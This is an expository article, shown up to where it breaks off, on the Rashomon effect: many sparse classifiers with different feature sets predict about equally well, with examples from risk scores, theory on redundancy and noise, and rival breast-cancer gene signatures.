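# The Rashomon Effect in Sparse Classifiers and What It Means for Explaining a Single Model

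## What is the Rashomon effect in sparse classifiers?

A classifier is a rule that uses measurements of a case, called features, to assign the case to a category. It might label a lesion malignant or benign, or predict whether a borrower will repay or default. On many data sets, quite different classifiers predict almost equally well, which statisticians and computer scientists call the Rashomon effect.

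The effect occurs in models of every kind, but it is easiest to see in sparse classifiers, whose output depends on only a small number of the available features. Anyone can read these features, called the classifier's support, from the finished rule, so it is easy to see when two equally accurate sparse classifiers have different supports. Such differences are a problem for anyone who wants to explain a prediction by naming the features behind it.

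### Two scores for breast lesions

*FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm that builds risk scores, which add up a few whole-number points and convert the total into a probability. For example, the algorithm produced these two scores for the risk that a breast lesion is malignant, using data on biopsy patients. Every feature is a yes-or-no question.

| Feature | Points in score 1 | Points in score 2 |
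|---|---|---|
| Oval shape | −2 | not used |
| Irregular shape | 4 | 4 |
| Circumscribed (sharply outlined) margin | −5 | −5 |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin | 2 | 2 |
| Age 45 or over | not used | 1 |
| Age 60 or over | 3 | 3 |

The algorithm chooses the points by minimising the logistic loss, which measures how badly a model's outputs fit the known answers. If y is +1 for a malignant lesion and −1 for a benign one, and s is the rescaled total, positive when malignancy is more likely, then each patient adds log(1 + exp(−y·s)) to the loss. This term is near zero when s has the right sign and is large in magnitude, and it grows as s gets larger in magnitude with the wrong sign. Minimising the loss alone would usually give most features some weight, so the algorithm also limits the number of features with nonzero weight to at most k. Both scores in the table use five features.

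A flexible model can achieve a low loss on the patients used to fit it by fitting their peculiarities, so researchers test models on held-out cases, which were not used in the fitting. The usual measure for a classifier is held-out accuracy, the share of those cases it gets right. For a risk score it is often the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen malignant case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Score 1 has a held-out AUC of 0.853 and score 2 has 0.859. A gap of that size on a single split of the data gives little reason to prefer either score.

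This is a mild example, since the supports differ in one feature and both scores draw on the same three underlying facts (shape, margin and age). Yet the scores disagree about a 62-year-old patient with an oval lesion whose margin is neither circumscribed nor spiculated. Score 1 gives her 3 − 2 = 1 point, which its conversion table turns into a 42.4% risk. Score 2 gives her 3 + 1 = 4 points and a 57.9% risk. A clinic that classified lesions with a 50% risk cutoff would call hers benign under Score 1 and malignant under Score 2.

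### Breiman's thirty variables

The statistician Breiman (2001) named the effect in *Statistical Modeling* after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four people witness a violent incident from different vantage points. As Breiman retells it, they report the same facts in court, but their stories of what happened are very different. In statistics, the effect is that a class of functions contains "a multitude of different descriptions", all with about the same minimum error rate. The descriptions are equations, and the class is the family of equations the analyst has chosen to consider.

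Breiman's main example concerns supports, the sets of variables that models use. Suppose an analyst wants the best five-variable linear regression from 30 variables. Breiman puts the number of candidate subsets at "about 140,000"; the exact number is 30!/(5!·25!) = 142,506. Analysts usually keep the subset with the lowest residual sum of squares (the total squared gap between predicted and actual values) or the lowest test-set error. But there may be, "and generally are", many five-variable equations within 1.0% of the lowest. Breiman gives three, which use variables 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27; variables 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22; and variables 2, 7, 8, 11 and 28. Only variable 8 appears twice, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in the other.

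Breiman's illustration is limited because it uses linear regression, which predicts a number rather than a category, and because he names no data set and does not count the near-ties. But he extends the point to logistic regression, a standard classification method. An analyst who prunes 15 variables to four chooses among 1,365 subsets, and a slight change in the data will "very possibly" produce a different four and a different conclusion about which variables are important.

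The observation predates 2001. Breiman quotes a 1989 textbook in which McCullagh and Nelder warned that data will often point almost equally to several models. Breiman named the effect and argued against inferring nature's mechanism from a fitted equation. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts the effect but disputes Breiman's view of simple models.

### The Rashomon set and the Rashomon ratio

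"About the same error" needs a definition before anyone can count anything. Let F be a class of models, L(f) the loss of model f, and L* the lowest loss that any model in F attains. Choose a tolerance ε, the loss above the best that a model may have and still count as equally good. The Rashomon set is then

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }.

*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines the set this way and adds the Rashomon ratio, the size of R(ε) divided by the size of F. Size is the number of models if the class is finite and all models are weighted equally, or a volume if the models have continuous weights. *Why are there many equally good models?* (Parikh, 2026) uses the same two definitions. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) measures the tolerance from a reference model fixed in advance, such as a decision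 rule already in use at a hospital, instead of from the best model in the sample.

The Rashomon set and the Rashomon ratio both depend on the model class, the loss and the tolerance. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) includes a toy data set small enough to show this by hand. It has 100 cases and two yes-or-no features, with 25 cases for each of the four combinations of answers. A case is positive when exactly one answer is yes. There are 16 ways to label the four combinations. A linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, can produce 14 of them. Six of the 16 depend on at most one feature. The results below count each pattern of predictions once.

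| Class | Loss | L* | ε | Rashomon set | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 patterns | error rate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6% |
| All 16 patterns | error rate | 0 | 0.25 | 5 | 31% |
| 14 linear patterns | error rate | 0.25 | 0 | 4 | 29% |
| 14 linear patterns | error rate | 0.25 | 0.25 | 10 | 71% |
| 14 linear patterns | error rate | 0.25 | 0.5 | 14 | 100% |
| 14 linear patterns | missed positives cost double | 0.25 | 0 | 2 | 14% |
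| 6 patterns with at most one feature | error rate | 0.5 | 0 | 6 | 100% |

The data are the same in every row, yet the ratio runs from 6% to 100%. In the last row, where the limit is one feature, the two supports tie exactly because both are useless. Every classifier in that class is right on 50 cases out of 100. A model in a Rashomon set is close to the best in its class, but the best may still be bad, so a tie between supports is interesting only when the tied models also predict well.

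The size of the tolerance varies a good deal in practice. Breiman's 1.0% is relative to the lowest error. *FasterRisk* also uses a relative tolerance, and by default it admits models with a logistic loss up to 30% above that of the best sparse model found. The two percentages apply to different losses, so they are not directly comparable. Marx and colleagues propose making the tolerance wide enough that the set probably includes the model that will perform best in deployment, since a model that is slightly worse on the training data may turn out better in use. An analyst can estimate this width from confidence intervals for held-out performance.

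The definition of a Rashomon set depends on which loss it uses. Semenova and colleagues distinguish the empirical Rashomon set, which uses loss on the training data, from the true Rashomon set, which uses expected loss over the whole population and cannot be observed directly. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, notes that researchers now usually judge whether models perform equally well by their accuracy on a random held-out test set. D'Amour compares the existence of several equally good models to a failure of identifiability, in which the available evidence is not enough to determine one answer. D'Amour and some 40 co-authors had earlier studied the same problem as underspecification, in which the data and training procedure support several different models equally well.

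*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, uses an even broader definition. It puts two models in the same Rashomon set when they differ by no more than a chosen threshold on each of several chosen performance measures. An analyst can therefore require models to be nearly equal in both accuracy and calibration, for example. But closeness between pairs is not transitive. A first model can be close to a second and the second to a third while the first and third are too far apart. The older definition avoids this problem by measuring every model against one benchmark.

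### Weights, supports and predictions

Two members of a Rashomon set may differ in their weights on a shared support, in their supports, or in their predictions for particular cases. Researchers often conflate these differences, but two models can differ in one of these ways and not another.

Breiman reports training a small neural network 100 times on data with only three input variables, from different random starting weights, and finding 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Three variables have only seven non-empty subsets, so most of the 32 solutions must have shared a support (the set of variables a model uses) with another solution. For sparse linear models, Liu and Lodi (2026), in *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*, explicitly contrast earlier work on good models with the same support but different coefficients with *FasterRisk*, which returns accurate scores with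 different supports. They collect the Rashomon set at the level of supports. One way to write such a set is to let L(S) be the lowest loss attainable with only the features in S, and to keep every S of at most k features for which L(S) ≤ L* + ε. The number of supports is finite, whereas a single support with continuous weights usually contributes infinitely many near-optimal models, most of them trivial variations on each other.

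*Finding Optimal Diverse Feature Sets with Alternative Feature Selection* (2023) points out that most Rashomon-set methods track the range of each feature's importance across good models. They do not search for whole feature sets that differ from one another by a required amount, so they give only partial information about alternative supports.

Classifiers that use the same features can still make conflicting predictions. In the toy data of Marx and colleagues, the four best linear classifiers all use both features, yet any two of them disagree on 50 of the 100 cases. The same paper also shows two classifiers that agree on every training case but lead to different conclusions about which of two features is important. Marx and colleagues reserve the term predictive multiplicity for conflicting predictions. They found it in records from COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will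 reoffend, where a linear classifier only 1% less accurate than the best one changed the prediction for over 17% of individuals.

The different kinds of variety do not always increase together. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 neural networks while varying one source of randomness at a time. Varying the initial weights often left fewer networks within the tolerance than varying the order of the training data, but those networks disagreed more in their predictions. The study also compared attributions, which are scores for how much each feature contributed to an output, among networks that gave the same answer. Larger Rashomon sets did not reliably show lower agreement in attributions either. Attributions are a looser measure than supports, since a network may depend to some degree on every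 input, but the result is still evidence against inferring one kind of multiplicity from another. The subject here is different supports, whether or not the predictions also differ.

### The worry about explanations

Models that predict about equally well can rely on different features. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) fitted several kinds of model to a 23-feature data set from the credit-scoring company FICO, then scrambled one feature at a time to see how much each model's loss rose. Scrambling the feature for revolving debt raised the loss of a logistic regression by 23%. It made no difference to an additive risk model, which relied most on the number of recent credit inquiries. The two models were right on 73.1% and 73.8% of test cases. The explanation for why an applicant looks risky may therefore be debt or inquiries, depending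 on which model the lender happened to fit.

Examples like this suggest an argument against single-model explanations, that is, statements drawn from one trained model about which inputs it relies on:

1. An explanation of a trained model names features A, B and C.
2. Another model, with support D, E and F, predicts just as well.
3. Predictive performance therefore gives no reason to prefer the first model to the second.
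4. So the explanation that names A, B and C is arbitrary.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that an explanation, however faithful, describes only "one arbitrary member" of a Rashomon set, and that another training run could have produced an equally valid model that works differently inside.

But the conclusion is incomplete until we know what the explanation was meant to establish. The first breast-lesion score deducts two points for an oval shape. Someone who cites that deduction might mean that this score uses oval shape, which is a claim about one fixed rule. They might instead mean that every good score must use oval shape. That is a claim about a whole Rashomon set, and it has no definite content until the class, the loss and the tolerance are fixed. Or they might mean that oval shape is related to whether lesions are malignant, which would be true or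 false even if nobody had ever fitted a score.

Writers use the Rashomon effect to question different claims. Breiman was concerned with claims about the world. He describes two statisticians who fit different models to the same data, each of which passes the standard checks, and who come away with different pictures of nature's mechanism. Marx and colleagues likewise warn against using one model's explanation to draw conclusions about the process that generated the data before ruling out multiplicity. Parikh also says that when good models highlight different variables, data alone cannot settle which ones truly matter for the outcome. Rudin and colleagues instead question claims about all good models, since a variable that one model uses heavily need not be important to every model that performs well.

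Fisher and colleagues say "model reliance" where others say "importance", to make clear that they are measuring how much a prediction model's accuracy depends on a variable. To draw conclusions about the process that generated the data, they rely on what they describe as a hope that a variable is as important to some of the well-performing models as it is to that process.

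## Why do so many small feature subsets predict equally well?

Small feature subsets can predict equally well because several features carry the same information, so one can replace another. There can also be so many possible subsets that some fit the known labels by luck. Noise in the labels can also make it harder to tell a better model from a worse one. The cause matters because collecting more data gets rid of lucky fits, does nothing about redundancy, and undoes only part of the effect of noise.

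### Many features measuring one thing

Suppose that a disease changes the activity of many genes through one underlying process, which nobody measures directly. Let y be +1 for a patient with the disease and −1 for a patient without it, with both equally common. The level of the process is

z = μy + τ·noise,

and the measured activity of gene j is a noisy reading of that level:

x_j = z + σ·noise_j.

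Each noise term is an independent standard normal variable. The parameter μ sets how far the disease shifts the process, τ sets how much the process varies among patients with the same diagnosis, and σ sets how much individual readings vary around the true level.

A simple classifier averages k of these features and predicts disease when the average is positive. Since the features are equally informative, no other rule based on the same k features does better. For a patient with the disease, the average is normal with mean μ and variance τ² + σ²/k. Averaging divides the variance of the separate reading errors by k, but it leaves τ² alone, because all the readings share that part of the variation. The classifier is right when the average is above zero, which happens with probability

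Φ( μ / √(τ² + σ²/k) ),

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t. By symmetry, the same formula holds for patients without the disease.

With μ = 1.5 and τ = σ = 1, the accuracy is about 85.6% for one feature, 91.5% for five and 92.8% for 20, and it approaches 93.3% as the number of features grows. The formula depends on how many features the classifier averages, not on which ones, so with 20,000 such features, all of the roughly 4 × 10^67 subsets of size 20 are equally accurate. An analyst could split the features into 1,000 non-overlapping subsets of 20 and build an equally accurate classifier from each. Any two of these classifiers would disagree about roughly 3% of patients.

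The features in this example are not near-copies. Two of them have a correlation of about 0.76 across all patients, but only 0.5 among patients with the same diagnosis.

The near-tie does not require equally informative features. A single feature with σ = 0.5 is right 91.0% of the time, and one with σ = 1.5 is right 79.7% of the time. Averages of 20 features of each kind are right 93.2% and 92.3% of the time. The gap shrinks from eleven points to less than one because averaging removes most of the reading error and leaves the variation that all the features share. Real gene-expression data, in which even random gene subsets can predict well, are certainly messier than this example.

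Adding more patients would measure the percentages more precisely but would not break these ties, because the percentages already describe the whole population. The ties do depend on the limit on the number of features. The average of all 20,000 features predicts slightly better than any average of 20, so an analyst who set no limit would have a single best classifier.

### Fitting random labels

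Subsets can also tie when they contain no information about the labels. If the features are pure noise and a coin flip decides each label, a linear classifier with enough features may still separate the two classes perfectly. A standard result gives the probability that this happens.

Take n points described by k features, in general position, which means that any k or fewer of the points are linearly independent. There are 2^n ways to label them with two classes. The number of labellings that a hyperplane through the origin can separate is

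C(n, k) = 2·[ (n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose k−1) ].

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Suppose some hyperplane separates a labelling of n points, and a new point is added. If a separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, so the labelling yields two separable labellings of n + 1 points. Otherwise it yields one. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so C(n, k−1) labellings yield two. Hence C(n+1, k) = C(n, k) + C(n, k−1), and applying this rule repeatedly from C(1, k) = 2 gives the sum above. The theorem is named after Thomas Cover, but Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, credits several earlier authors and traces their proof back to the mathematician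 Schläfli.

The probability that k noise features separate n randomly labelled points is C(n, k) / 2^n, which equals the chance of getting fewer than k heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With 100 cases and 50 features, this is the chance of fewer than 50 heads in 99 tosses, which is exactly one half. The table shows other values, along with the average number of separating subsets in a data set of 100 cases and 20,000 noise features.

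| Features in the subset (k) | Chance that a given subset separates 100 cases | Average number of separating subsets among 20,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 × 10^−24 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 3 × 10^−18 | 9 × 10^18 |
| 40 | 2% | 3 × 10^122 |
| 50 | 50% | 2 × 10^150 |
| 60 | 98% | 10^176 |

Finding a separating subset of size 40 doesn't require a clever search. An analyst could cut the 20,000 features into 500 blocks of 40 and test each block once. About 11 of the blocks would separate the cases perfectly, and the chance that none would is about 15 in a million. But a five-feature rule that separated 100 cases would be good evidence that the features contain some information about the labels, because even a search through every possible set of five would have at most about a 0.02% chance of finding a perfect fit in pure noise.

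The count refers to adjustable weights, which may differ in number from the features. An adjustable threshold adds one weight. Cover extended the result to curved boundaries, and *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) states it for points that a nonlinear transformation first maps into another space. A quadratic boundary in nine features has 55 weights, so it can separate 100 randomly labelled points about 84% of the time. A small support therefore protects less against lucky fits when the classifier's boundary can curve.

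Cover summarised the result as a capacity of two random patterns per weight. A linear classifier will probably fit random labels if there are fewer patterns than that, and probably fail if there are more. But this assumes the features were chosen without looking at the labels, and an analyst who searches for a good subset does look at them.

### How much does choosing the subset add?

Xu, Ohzeki and Kabashima (2025), in *Storage capacity of perceptron with variable selection*, asked how many random labels a linear classifier (a perceptron, in their terms) can fit when it may use the best possible subset. They write α for the number of cases divided by the number of available features, and ρ for the share of the available features that the classifier uses. Their answer has four regimes:

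- When α is below ρ, every subset separates the cases. There are then fewer cases than selected features, so a linear classifier can produce any labelling.
- When α is between ρ and 2ρ, a typical subset still separates them, though a small fraction of subsets fail. The upper limit is Cover's two patterns per weight.
- When α is above 2ρ but below a higher limit, a typical subset fails, yet the number of exceptional subsets that succeed is still exponentially large in the number of features.
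- Above the higher limit, no subset works.

With 100 cases and 20,000 features, α is 0.005. Typical subsets of 60 features succeed because 2ρ is 0.006, which is above α. With 40 features, 2ρ falls to 0.004, below α, so typical subsets fail and only a selected one works. This agrees with the 98% and 2% in the table.

The higher limit is hard to locate because a few unusual data sets with enormous counts can pull up an average count like those in the table. The average of 9 × 10^18 for subsets of size 10 does not prove that a typical data set contains even one. Xu and colleagues therefore estimated the logarithm of the count for a typical data set and looked for the value of α at which it falls to zero. They used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that studies several copies of a system and then extends the result to a number of copies approaching zero, though not with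 mathematical rigor. They also assumed replica symmetry, meaning that the copies are interchangeable, but found with a stability test that this assumption fails once α exceeds 2ρ. The higher limit lies in that region, so their value for it is an approximation. They expect the general picture to hold because similar approximations have given the right qualitative behaviour in related problems.

Their simulations support a narrower claim. Finding the best subset is computationally intractable, so they used an algorithm that adds features one at a time, on data with 64, 128 and 256 features and 1,000 trials for each size. It separated more random cases than 2ρ, Cover's limit for a random subset. Each success is a real separating subset, so the simulations establish that selection beats this limit, but they cannot show where selection stops helping. The results fell short of the predicted limit,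 and the algorithm found no solutions above about 1.5 cases per available feature.

Lage-Castellanos, Pagnani and Weigt (2009), in *Statistical mechanics of sparse generalization and model selection*, had reached a similar conclusion from the opposite direction, by fixing the number of randomly labelled cases and asking how few features a perfect fit requires. A random subset needs half as many features as there are cases. Using a replica calculation that also assumes symmetry, they found that a well-chosen subset needs far fewer. Penalising the sum of the absolute weights, as the lasso does, required fewer features than random choice but more than the optimum.

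### Why held-out cases expose lucky fits

A lucky subset fits the training labels because the analyst used those labels, and not the labels of new cases, to choose it and tune its weights. A 40-feature rule that separates 100 noise cases will get about 50 of 100 new ones right, with a standard deviation of 5, and its chance of getting 70 or more right is about 1 in 25,000. By contrast, a rule that averages 20 of the redundant features in the disease example is still right about 92.8% of the time on new patients. Two subsets that tie in training may therefore be equally good or equally worthless, and the analyst can find out which by measuring their accuracy on held-out cases.

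This works only if the held-out cases are not used to select a fit. An analyst who scored a million lucky fits on the same 100 held-out cases would find, on average, about 40 that got 70 or more right. Keeping the best of them would mean using the held-out set as a second training set.

Cover's report also explains why a perfect fit to the training cases is such weak evidence about new ones. He calls a new point ambiguous if two hyperplanes both separate the training cases correctly but put the new point in different classes. For classifiers without an adjustable threshold, his argument gives this a probability of C(n, k−1)/C(n, k) when every separable labelling is equally likely. For 100 cases, the probability is about 60% with 40 features and 84% with 50. So even after the analyst has chosen a support, the training data often don't determine the prediction for a new case. Cover considered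 it a common mistake, at least for random labels, to expect a large training set to remove this ambiguity.

More data removes these fits. With 700 randomly labelled cases instead of 100, the average number of separating 40-feature subsets among 20,000 noise features falls from 3 × 10^122 to less than 10^−20, so almost certainly none exists.

If a true sparse rule exists, more cases can lead the analyst to the features it uses. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues studied noiseless labels that depended on 5% of the features, in data where all the features were independent of one another. With few cases, the sparsest perfect fit used fewer features than the true rule. As the number of cases grew, the share of features it used rose towards the correct 5%, and at about 0.8 cases per available feature, the selected set was almost exactly right. For 20,000 features, that would mean about 16,000 cases.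 This result depends on the features being independent, because no feature can then stand in for another.

### Noisy labels and finite samples

Most problems fall between perfect information and pure noise. The features are informative, but the labels are partly unpredictable and the sample is limited. In the disease example, averages of five and 20 features differ by 1.3 percentage points in true accuracy, while the standard error of an accuracy near 92% measured on 100 test patients is about 2.7 points. Parikh describes the same problem for a model class. The gap between a model's loss on the sample and its loss in the population is at most on the order of √(d/n), where d measures the flexibility of the class and n is the sample size. Models whose true losses differ by less than this are hard to tell apart.

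In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in four steps that noisy labels lead to a large Rashomon ratio.

1. Noise makes a model's loss more variable. Suppose a model errs on 5% of cases and someone then flips each label with probability 20%. Its error rate rises to 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 23%. The variance of its loss on a single case rises from 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.048 to 0.23 × 0.77 = 0.177.
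2. A more variable loss makes training performance a worse guide to performance on new cases. The bound that Semenova and colleagues prove for this gap grows with the variance and shrinks with the sample size.
3. Analysts notice the gap when they validate their models, and they switch to a simpler class. On four data sets, the depth that cross-validation chose for a decision tree fell as the researchers added label noise.
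4. A larger share of the simpler class is nearly optimal. Making a class more complex adds good models, but it adds bad ones faster.

Semenova and colleagues prove the last and least obvious step for decision trees on yes-or-no features, under assumptions that include the existence of some uninformative features. They also computed ratios on 19 data sets, using either decision trees with depths from one to seven or linear models with one to four features, and the ratios fell as the models became more complex. Very simple classes are an exception. In their 2019 study of 52 data sets, they found that as such a class grows, its best model at first improves while the ratio stays about the same or rises. The ratio starts to fall only once the best model's loss has levelled off.

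A simpler class can also have a larger ratio without containing more good models, because it has fewer models in total. Rudin and colleagues treat the simple models as representatives of the larger class, so a high share of good models among them suggests many good models overall. This interpretation is reasonable, but it does not give the number of good models.

An experiment that kept the model class fixed provides better evidence. Semenova and colleagues took 12 data sets, flipped up to 25% of the labels, and counted the sparse decision trees of depth four in the Rashomon set, with 25 random draws at each noise level. On average, the number of trees rose with the noise. The trees' predictions also tended to become more diverse, except on two data sets (one of them FICO's credit data), where the diversity stayed about the same. They acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon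 sets rests mostly on experiments like these. They also warn that it may fail for losses that punish large errors heavily, since one badly misclassified outlier could then determine which models count as good. The experiment counted trees and patterns of predictions, not the feature subsets the trees used. Those subsets probably become more varied as the number of trees grows, but the additional trees could also be rearrangements of the same features.

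Label noise should produce more near-ties even if the analyst never changes the model class. Flipping each label with probability q turns an error rate of L into q + (1 − 2q)L, which multiplies the difference between any two models' error rates by 1 − 2q. Suppose two models err on 5% and 7% of cases and the tolerance is 1.5 percentage points. If the first is the best in its class, the second is outside the Rashomon set. With 20% of the labels flipped, the error rates become 23% and 24.2%, and the second model is inside the set.

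More data with the same noise would not widen that gap again. Parikh says that multiplicity from noise and finite samples vanishes in the limit of infinite data, provided the model class contains the process that generated the data. This holds if the tolerance shrinks as the sample grows, as it would if it reflected only uncertainty about which model is best. If the tolerance is fixed, say at one percentage point because smaller differences don't matter, more data removes the sampling error but the Rashomon set stays enlarged.

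### What unlimited data would leave

Parikh divides the causes of the Rashomon effect into three groups. Statistical causes are noise and finite samples. Structural causes lie in the learning problem and persist however large the sample is. Examples are a loss with several separate minima, or unmeasured variables that leave several explanations equally consistent with everything we can observe. Procedural causes come from the analyst's choices, such as using an algorithm that stops at different solutions on different runs or deliberately restricting the model class.

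The causes can combine, as they do in the disease example. The unmeasured process z makes so many features interchangeable, yet the average of all 20,000 is still uniquely best. Exact ties appear only when the analyst allows at most 20 features, which is a procedural choice in Parikh's terms. Parikh notes that such limits tend to produce many similar models when features are correlated or the signal is spread over many of them. More data does not reduce this procedural multiplicity, and the analyst can end it only by giving up sparsity.

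Exact redundancy leaves a tie even when the analyst sets no limit on the number of features. The Markov boundary makes this precise. A set M of features is a Markov blanket of the label if, once the values in M are known, the other features together give no further information about the label. A Markov boundary is a Markov blanket that loses this property if any feature is removed. In the disease example, the only Markov boundary contains all 20,000 features, since each reading adds a little information about z.

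Suppose that the label depends on features 1 and 3, and that feature 2 is an exact copy of feature 1. Then {1, 3} and {2, 3} are both Markov boundaries. Each set contains all the information the data holds about the label, so the best classifiers built on them have exactly the same accuracy on the whole population. The number of Markov boundaries grows quickly as more features are copied. If a label depends on ten genes and a chip measures each gene with three identical probes, there are 3^10 = 59,049 Markov boundaries.

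Two features can be interchangeable for prediction without being exact copies of each other. Statnikov and Aliferis (2010), in *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity*, give an example with three genes, A, B and C, in which {A, C} and {B, C} are both Markov boundaries although neither A nor B determines the other. One way to build such a case is to let A and B each be low, medium or high, and to let the disease depend on C and on whether A is high. If B is high exactly when A is high, but is otherwise low or medium at random, then B predicts the disease as well as A does. In their example, A is a cause of the disease and B is not, so an algorithm that returned only {B, C} would miss a cause without losing accuracy.

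Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues (2013), in *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries*, note that the intersection property guarantees a single Markov boundary. Roughly, this property requires that if A adds nothing once B is known, and B adds nothing once A is known, then A and B together add nothing. Two copies of an informative feature violate it, because each adds nothing once the other is known, but together they add information. According to *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021), the features that belong to every Markov boundary are the "strongly relevant" ones, meaning those with no substitute. In the example with the copy, only feature 3 is strongly relevant, and it is not enough on its own to predict the label as well as possible.

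Researchers disagree about how often real data have several Markov boundaries. Statnikov and colleagues call such data common in practical applications. *Compositional Covariate Importance Testing via Partial Conjunction of Bivariate Hypotheses* (2025) argues that, trivial cases aside, such data should be "vanishingly rare". Its example has four features that always add up to a fixed total, as percentages do. If the outcome depends only on the sum of the first two, the last two are just as informative, because each pair's sum determines the other's. But changing the second feature's weight in that sum from 1 to 0.999 leaves only one nontrivial boundary. *Causal inference in degenerate systems* (2017) proves a similar general result, that adding a little noise to every feature outside one chosen Markov boundary makes that boundary unique.

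The argument is convincing about exact ties, but it rules out few near-ties. Suppose we copy a single feature from the disease example, which is right 85.6% of the time, and add a small error with standard deviation 0.01 to the copy. The original is now strictly better, by about 0.0006 percentage points. An analyst would need on the order of a hundred million test cases to detect the difference, and any tolerance used in practice would admit both features. The Markov boundary can therefore be unique even when the Rashomon set is very large.

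Statnikov and Aliferis tested how much of the multiplicity remains in large samples. They generated artificial data designed to mimic real gene-expression measurements, with between 300 and 30,000 samples, and used an algorithm to list gene sets that predicted as well as possible. The number of such sets fell at first as the sample grew, but from 4,500 samples onward it stayed between 160 and 644. When they discarded every set that contained another set on the list, between 53 and 279 remained. The algorithm judged ties by statistical tests, so some of these sets may predict slightly better than others. The result also depends on how faithfully the artificial data copy the real redundancy among genes. Still, the plateau is hard to explain by small samples alone. Statnikov and Aliferis attribute it to relations among the genes. They also list further sources of redundancy in real laboratory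 data, including measurement errors that affect neighbouring probes together and processing steps that make genes look more alike than they are.

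## How often do different feature subsets tie on real data?

It is hard to say how often feature subsets tie in general, because most of the evidence comes from cancer research. A single cancer experiment can measure thousands of genes in each of about a hundred patients. Researchers use such data to build gene signatures, which are lists of genes whose activity predicts a diagnosis or the course of a disease.

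By 2003, three groups had published gene signatures that predicted breast cancer outcomes with some success, but the signatures had very few genes in common. One group's list of 456 genes shared 17 with a second group's list of 231 and two with the third group's list. The groups had studied different patients with different equipment and methods, so the mismatch did not necessarily mean that many gene lists work equally well.

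### Rival gene lists from the same patients

Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, removed those differences by using one data set and one method. Their data came from the second group, led by Laura van 't Veer, which had built a 70-gene signature to predict whether a breast cancer would spread within five years. After filtering, the data covered 96 patients and 5,852 genes. Following van 't Veer's method, Ein-Dor and colleagues ranked the genes by correlation with outcome in 77 training patients, built a classifier from the top 70, and tested it on the other 19. Then they built classifiers from the genes ranked 71 to 140, 141 to 210, and so on. Seven of these lower groups predicted as well as the top 70, and the lowest of the seven consisted of genes ranked 701 to 770.

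With 19 test patients, one error changes accuracy by about five percentage points, so Ein-Dor and colleagues repeated the exercise on 1,000 random divisions of the patients. In more than 70% of them, at least one lower group matched or beat the top 70 on both the training and the test patients. The average number of such groups was about four. Some of these matches are probably luck, because each division gave many groups a chance to match. Luck is unlikely to explain most of them, though, since classifiers fitted to shuffled outcomes got about half of the patients wrong.

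The top 70 genes also changed with the choice of patients. Any two training sets of 77 had at least 58 patients in common, yet their top-70 lists shared only 33.7 genes on average. When the researchers simulated drawing new patients by sampling from the 96 with replacement, the overlap fell to 12.2. Two lists of 70 picked at random from the 5,852 genes would share fewer than one on average. The leading genes' correlations with outcome were between 0.3 and 0.5, and with 77 patients each correlation had a random error of about 0.1, so hundreds of genes were too close together to rank reliably.

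Michiels, Koscielny and Hill (2005), in *Prediction of cancer outcome with microarrays*, applied a similar test to the seven largest published studies that predicted cancer outcome from gene activity. They drew many random training sets from each study, and the selected genes depended strongly on which patients were in the training set. Their later review, *Interpretation of microarray data in cancer* (2007), gives details for the van 't Veer data. They had drawn 78 of the 97 patients 500 times and kept the 50 genes most correlated with outcome each time. Across the draws, 564 different genes were selected at least once. Only 14 of the 70 genes in the published signature were selected in more than half of the draws, and ten genes outside the signature were also selected that often.

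But an unstable gene list is not enough to show that many good subsets exist. Michiels and colleagues found that the resulting classifiers did no better than chance in five of the seven studies. If the genes contain no information, the lists will still change from sample to sample, and the subsets will tie only because all of them are useless. In *Microarrays and molecular research*, a commentary on these results, Ioannidis (2005) warned that such noisy data can yield spurious findings that survive validation.

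The 70-gene signature does have some predictive value. Among 180 patients outside the original study, it classified 93% of those whose cancer spread as high-risk, but also 47% of those whose cancer did not spread. A second validation on 307 patients gave similar figures. The rival breast-cancer lists are therefore tied at a modest level of performance, and there may be a better list that nobody has found.

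Rival signatures can also agree about individual patients. MDedge's *Four Gene Profiles Predict Similar Ca Outcomes* reports that Cheng Fan and colleagues compared five published gene profiles on tumours from the same 295 women. Four of the five gave concordant predictions, although they tested different genes. *Pathway analysis reveals functional convergence of gene expression profiles in breast cancer* compared the 70-gene signature with one derived from wound healing. The signatures shared only two genes but were enriched for 142 of the same gene modules, groups of genes that earlier studies had linked to cancer. So two supports can share almost no genes and still reflect much of the same biology.

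### Signatures made of random genes

All seven rival lists that Ein-Dor and colleagues found came from the top 770 genes, and about 1,234 of the 5,852 genes were significantly correlated with outcome. Their experiment therefore compared informative genes with other informative genes. A harsher test compares a signature with genes drawn at random.

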